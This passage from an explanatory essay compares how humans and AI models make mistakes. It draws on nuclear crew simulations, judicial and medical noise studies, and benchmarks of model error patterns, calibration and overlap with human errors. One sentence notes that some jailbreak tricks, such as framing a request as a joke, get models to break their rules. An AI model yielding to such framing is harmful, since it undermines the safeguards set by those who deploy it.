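The crews had more time before the second deadline, and the false readings became easier to spot. The NRC concluded that analysts should focus more on such changes and less on fixed features, such as whether the same crew does both tasks. Analysts using the NRC's newer model of dependence start by examining how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task.

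### Seven crews, three ways to fail

The seven late crews all had the same problem. Their procedure told them to start the emergency cooling when two of the three steam generators were nearly empty, but two of the gauges were stuck at too high a level. NRC recorded how each crew missed this:

| What the crew did | Number of crews | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected the gauges but concentrated on restoring the water supply | 2 | 4 and 7 |
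| Read the current levels without looking at how they had changed | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 |
| Displayed the changes over time but didn't react to them | 2 | 15 and 24 |

The emergency made failure likely, but crews failed in different ways. By the measure of spread used earlier for models, the effective number of failure types is 2.9 out of a possible 3. A company that grouped failures by their remedy might count only one or two types. An alarm for a stuck gauge would probably have helped the five crews that noticed nothing wrong. In one of the other two crews, the operators suspected the gauges but their supervisor disagreed, and the alarm might have settled the dispute.

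The three successful crews also had little in common. One turned on a safety system it didn't need, which raised the pressure in the reactor and led the crew to start the cooling early. Another failed to lower the pressure as the procedure required, and the high pressure gave it a different reason to start the cooling. Only the third worked out that the gauges were wrong, and it had extra time because it had been slow with an earlier step.

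The 70% failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary operations, because the researchers designed the emergency to be difficult and the crews were one person short. The crews also normally trained for a loss of water only once every six years, and they did so with working gauges.

Each crew also faced each version of an emergency only once, so the results show how crews differ, but not whether the same crew would fail the same way again. Repeating the emergency would be an imperfect test, because the crew would remember the first run.

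### Differences between people

Researchers can repeat a case more easily when people have to judge it than when they have to respond to an emergency. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. The square of this noise corresponds to the variance in a model's error, but researchers measure it by asking different people, or the same person at different times.

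The book describes an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters, who set the price of a policy. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, so if one underwriter set a price of $9,500, another might set $16,700. Among the employees who estimated the cost of claims, the median difference was 43%.

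Some people are simply stricter or more generous than others, which Kahneman and colleagues call *level noise*. *Pattern noise* is what remains, such as one judge being unusually hard on fraud and another on robbery. The two combine as

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In an older experiment, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. The noise, measured as a standard deviation, was 3.4 years. Level noise, which is the variation in how strict judges are overall, and pattern noise were about 2.4 years each. A court could correct for level noise if it knew which judges were strict. Pattern noise is harder to correct because it depends on both the judge and the case.

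These figures measure disagreement, not error. A prison sentence can't be checked against a known correct answer, but two judges who give very different sentences for the same crime can't both be right.

### The same person on another day

Some of the pattern noise comes from people disagreeing with themselves, which Kahneman and colleagues call *occasion noise*. The judges saw each case only once, so researchers can't measure occasion noise from their results. To do that, they have to give people the same case again after they have forgotten it.

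Doctors have taken part in several such experiments. In one that *Noise* cites, 22 doctors twice judged how badly arteries were blocked in X-ray images of the heart, and disagreed with themselves between 63% and 92% of the time. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 pathologists examine the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They also measured how often different pathologists agreed:

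| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Consistency depends strongly on the case, as it did for the crews in Halden. The pathologists usually repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer, but for atypia, which lies between harmless and cancerous, a pathologist's two readings of the same biopsy differed 47% of the time. When two readings differ, at least one must be wrong, so at least 23% of the atypia readings were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since a pathologist can also give the same wrong diagnosis twice.

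The two columns are also surprisingly close, so much of the disagreement would have occurred even if one pathologist had done all the readings. If each pathologist had been consistent with themselves, the middle column would have been 100% throughout, and all the disagreement would have come from differences between people.

A second look by the same person is still less useful than a second opinion. *Noise* also describes an experiment in which people guessed the answers to factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later guessed again without warning. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy only about a tenth as much as averaging with somebody else's guess. When three weeks passed between the guesses, it improved accuracy about a third as much.

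## Models and people on the same tasks

A clerk who checks a model's entries is most useful if the two make different mistakes. But a manager who knows from experience where clerks go wrong may then look for the model's errors in the wrong places. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such differences cause much of the friction and risk in using AI. In their view, AI mistakes stand out for their weirdness more than for their frequency or severity. They contrast human and AI mistakes in four ways:

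| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At the edge of what the person knows | Anywhere, including the most basic facts |
| Clustering | One calculus mistake usually comes with others | Spread evenly over topics |
| Timing | More frequent when the person is tired or distracted | At seemingly random times |
| Confidence | Often accompanied by "I don't know" | Stated as confidently as correct answers |

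Many safeguards are designed around the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery. Schneier and Sanders expect some of these safeguards to work on AI, but think it also needs new ones. For example, a user can ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, which a person wouldn't put up with.

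Models also resemble people in several ways. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, as they change people's answers in opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar names, such as "America" when the right answer is a less familiar place, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as saying the request is a joke, resemble tricks that people use on each other.

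The essay relies on examples, not measurements, but later experiments bear on all four claims.

### Different weak spots

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested people as well as models. Four people answered each of 315 candidate prompts, using pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. They got 80.3% right, and half the prompts took them 90 seconds or less. The finished test kept 136 of these prompts, each solved by at least three of the four people.

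People scored 76% on mathematics and rule-following and 84% on pictures. The 18 models showed the opposite order, scoring 98% and 83%. The model scores cover only the 136 prompts that remained, so the order of the categories can be compared between people and models, but the percentages cannot. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

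Models' mistakes therefore cluster in some topics, though not the same ones as people's. The claim that models' mistakes are spread evenly holds up better on a smaller scale, since a model that failed one prompt usually passed close variants of it. People might do the same, but Kelly and colleagues gave them only the first prompt of each family of variants.

Choosing prompts that looked easy for people and that at least one model failed may exaggerate the contrast between people and models, because it leaves out tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

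Models did no better on the 86 prompts that all four people solved (89% correct) than on those that three solved (93%), and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86. But four answers per prompt are too few to tell which prompts people find harder. Luck alone would produce the same split between three and four correct answers if any one person had an 87% chance of solving each prompt. Each person answered a prompt only once, so the results show differences between people but not whether one person would repeat a mistake.

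Human difficulty predicts model difficulty much better on a test that nobody designed to make models fail. van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, collected 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. The clues to *advocaat*, for example, are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession (the word also means lawyer). Three people attempted each puzzle, and each model attempted it with the clues in all six possible orders. Accuracy rose with the number of people who had solved the puzzle:

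| Model | No people | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest reasoning setting | 73% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Even Sol, which did far better than the people overall, was wrong nearly six times as often on puzzles that no person solved as on puzzles that everyone solved. Rare words made puzzles harder for both people and models. This fits Schneier and Sanders's picture of people making mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, but here it applies to models too.

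### Mistakes about everyday things

People also make mistakes on questions they know enough to answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on a table and somebody turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When stew replaced coffee in the scene, fewer than 1% did. The wording suggests that the stew is about to go on the stove, so some people may have answered a slightly different question. But changing a single word that should have made no difference reversed the result, which supports the similarity that Schneier and Sanders see between models and people in opinion polls.

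People averaged 71% on the main set of questions. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched their pattern of errors, scored 61%, and its results across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90%, but resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan also repeated some questions that a second group of 70 people had answered wrongly. People often made the same mistake again and then defended it when asked to explain. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. Each question had only two possible endings, so anyone who was wrong twice gave the same wrong answer both times. But the second attempt came later in the same session, so some people may have remembered their first answer. The pathologists who reread biopsies after nine months were much less likely to remember their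 first readings.

### Fatigue

A model doesn't tire between conversations, but it does worse on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with up to 32 steps that depended on each other. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 (e^−0.44). At that rate, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step ones. The number of steps mattered more than the amount of text, since padding the context lowered the scores but hardly changed the rate of decline, and compressing it made the decline steeper.

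A longer task also offers more chances to go wrong, so this decline isn't evidence of anything like fatigue. The running-total experiment comes closer to such evidence, because accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. Models without reasoning did worse after their own earlier mistakes, so starting a new conversation may serve the same purpose for them as rotating the dealers.

### Admitting ignorance

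Some evidence supports Schneier and Sanders's claim about confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models gave to right answers and to wrong ones. Models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it was their own.

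Like models, people are often too confident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, which they describe as a fault models share with people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models with one person. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. The person and the two best models all scored about 0.10, but five models scored worse than guessing. On questions whose answers nobody could know, models tended to state 25%, the test's equivalent of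 "I don't know". One person can't represent people in general, but the result shows that some models can express doubt when asked to state their confidence as a number.

Models express uncertainty less often when they aren't asked to. Kelly and colleagues labelled Anthropic's models as hedging or offering alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Across all the models, only 4% of wrong responses avoided giving a definite answer. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct responses, so a user can't tell from these figures whether hedging is a sign of error.

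### Whether people and models miss the same items

Kappa measures how much two systems' failures overlap beyond chance, and it can also compare a model with a person. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used it to compare 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from black silhouettes in an earlier experiment. The comparison covered 80 silhouettes, with 16 possible answers for each.

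People did not agree closely even with each other. Kappa averaged 0.489 over the 45 pairs of people and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The models scored between 0.172 and 0.589, so all of them fell within the human range.

That comparison is slightly uneven, because Athreya and Malladi scored each model against all ten people together. When they scored each person against the other nine, kappa ran from 0.313, for the person with the most unusual errors, to 0.616. Of the 45 models, 34 fell within that range, including 22 of the 23 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

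Most models were still less typical than the average person. Of the 34 that were more accurate than people, 30 had a kappa below the average person's 0.489. The other four reached or passed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.589. A more accurate model is therefore not necessarily more human-like, and similarity to people can change between versions. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor on the silhouettes, but its kappa was only 0.329.

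The experiment also recorded which answer people gave most often, which kappa doesn't measure. Opus 4.6 chose the correct object for 62 of the 80 silhouettes and the most common human answer for 65, so on at least three silhouettes it gave the same wrong answer that people gave most often. With only 80 silhouettes, small differences between models mean little. Each model also ran only once, so the experiment can't show whether a model would repeat its errors.

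### One list of failure types for both

Van Noord and Voors went further and sorted human and model errors into the same types. They labelled the wrong answers of three models and of the better of the two people who had attempted all 200 puzzles. Leaving out a few answers that turned out to be acceptable, these were the results:

| Type of failure | Fietje 2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Person |
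|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1 | 17 | 7 | 47 |
| Fits two of the three clues | 35 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Fits one clue | 90 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Related form of the right word | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeats a clue | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits no clue | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row best supports the claim about admitted ignorance. The person left 60% of the failed puzzles blank for lack of a good enough answer. When Luna and Sol gave no answer, they had run out of tokens, mostly while reconsidering the same few candidates. However, the models were told to answer with a single word, which gave them little encouragement to say they didn't know.

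When the two strong models, Luna and Sol, did answer, they failed much as the person did. About half of the person's wrong answers fitted two clues, as did 29 of the models' 45. Fietje 2, a small Dutch model, failed differently, with a third of its failures repeating a clue or fitting none of them. The labels cover only one person and one order of the clues, so they can't show whether the person or any of the models would fail a puzzle in the same way again.

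A much larger comparison uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analysed wrong answers from over 1,300 people and two open models, one of them at three reasoning settings. For each wrong answer, an AI model took a short program that solved the puzzle and edited it until it produced the wrong grid. The edits showed what rule the solver might have followed. Another AI model then sorted the edited programs into seven types of error, with an eighth category for those that fitted none.

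In the most common type of error for both people and models, the solver chooses the right action but bases it on the wrong feature, for example by colouring the rightmost shape red when the rule is to colour the rarest one. This type accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method could explain. For the models, it ranged from 43% for GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning setting to 64% for Qwen3.5-27B. The human figure comes from a wider set of puzzles, so small differences between people and models mean little.

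LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the two weaker model settings, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the stronger models, which was not reliably better than chance. People and models failed on largely different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. A person and a strong model may therefore make similar kinds of errors on different puzzles, which would help a company that uses one to check the other.

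The method explained only about half of the errors, and it probably missed the ones where the solver made the rule more complicated. On invented errors whose type was known, it chose the right type at most 76% of the time, partly because different rules can produce the same wrong grid. No human labeled a sample of the real errors.

### Making models fail like people

Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, so that existing safeguards would catch them. A memory experiment shows that it is easier to make models fail as often as people than to make them fail in the same ways. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test.

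Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Wang and colleagues then made the models summarise the material in at most four short notes and answer from the notes alone. This brought their scores closer to people's, but often did not make them forget the same things people forgot.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given people and models the same tasks repeatedly and sorted both sets of failures with one list. The closest ones each lack a part:

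| Study | People | Models | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Four per prompt, once each | Six runs | Types for models only |
| Athreya and Malladi | Ten per image, once each | One run | Right or wrong, and which answer |
| van Noord and Voors | Three per puzzle, once each | Six clue orders | One list, for one person and one clue order |
| LeGris and colleagues | First attempts only | Ten runs | One list |
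| Studdiford and Lupyan | Second attempt at missed questions | Same questions | Right or wrong |

LeGris and colleagues gave each person up to three attempts and told them after each one whether it was right. Because of that feedback, a second attempt was a new task rather than a repeat of the first, and it was rightly left out of the comparison with models.

A better experiment could use 200 invoices drawn at random from a company's real work, not picked for difficulty. Thirty clerks would process them all twice, several months apart, without learning which ones they got wrong. Each model would process them at least twice in fresh conversations, with the same instructions and tools as the clerks and the same option to answer "I don't know". Asking clerks and models for a confidence figure would also test the claims about ignorance, and recording the order of the invoices would test those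 about fatigue.

People would then label each failure without knowing whether it came from a clerk or a model, using a list of failure types drawn from both. For each pair of failures on the same invoice, the researchers would check whether the types matched. They could compare one clerk's two attempts, two clerks, two runs of one model, and a clerk with a model. Comparing pairs would keep the result fair even if the models had more runs than the clerks.

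If each clerk fails on 10% of the invoices and half of those failures recur, each would produce about ten pairs, or 300 in all. At two minutes per invoice, the two rounds would take each clerk about 13 hours. The models would probably need more invoices than the clerks, because a model that fails on 1% of them would produce at most two pairs for every two runs.
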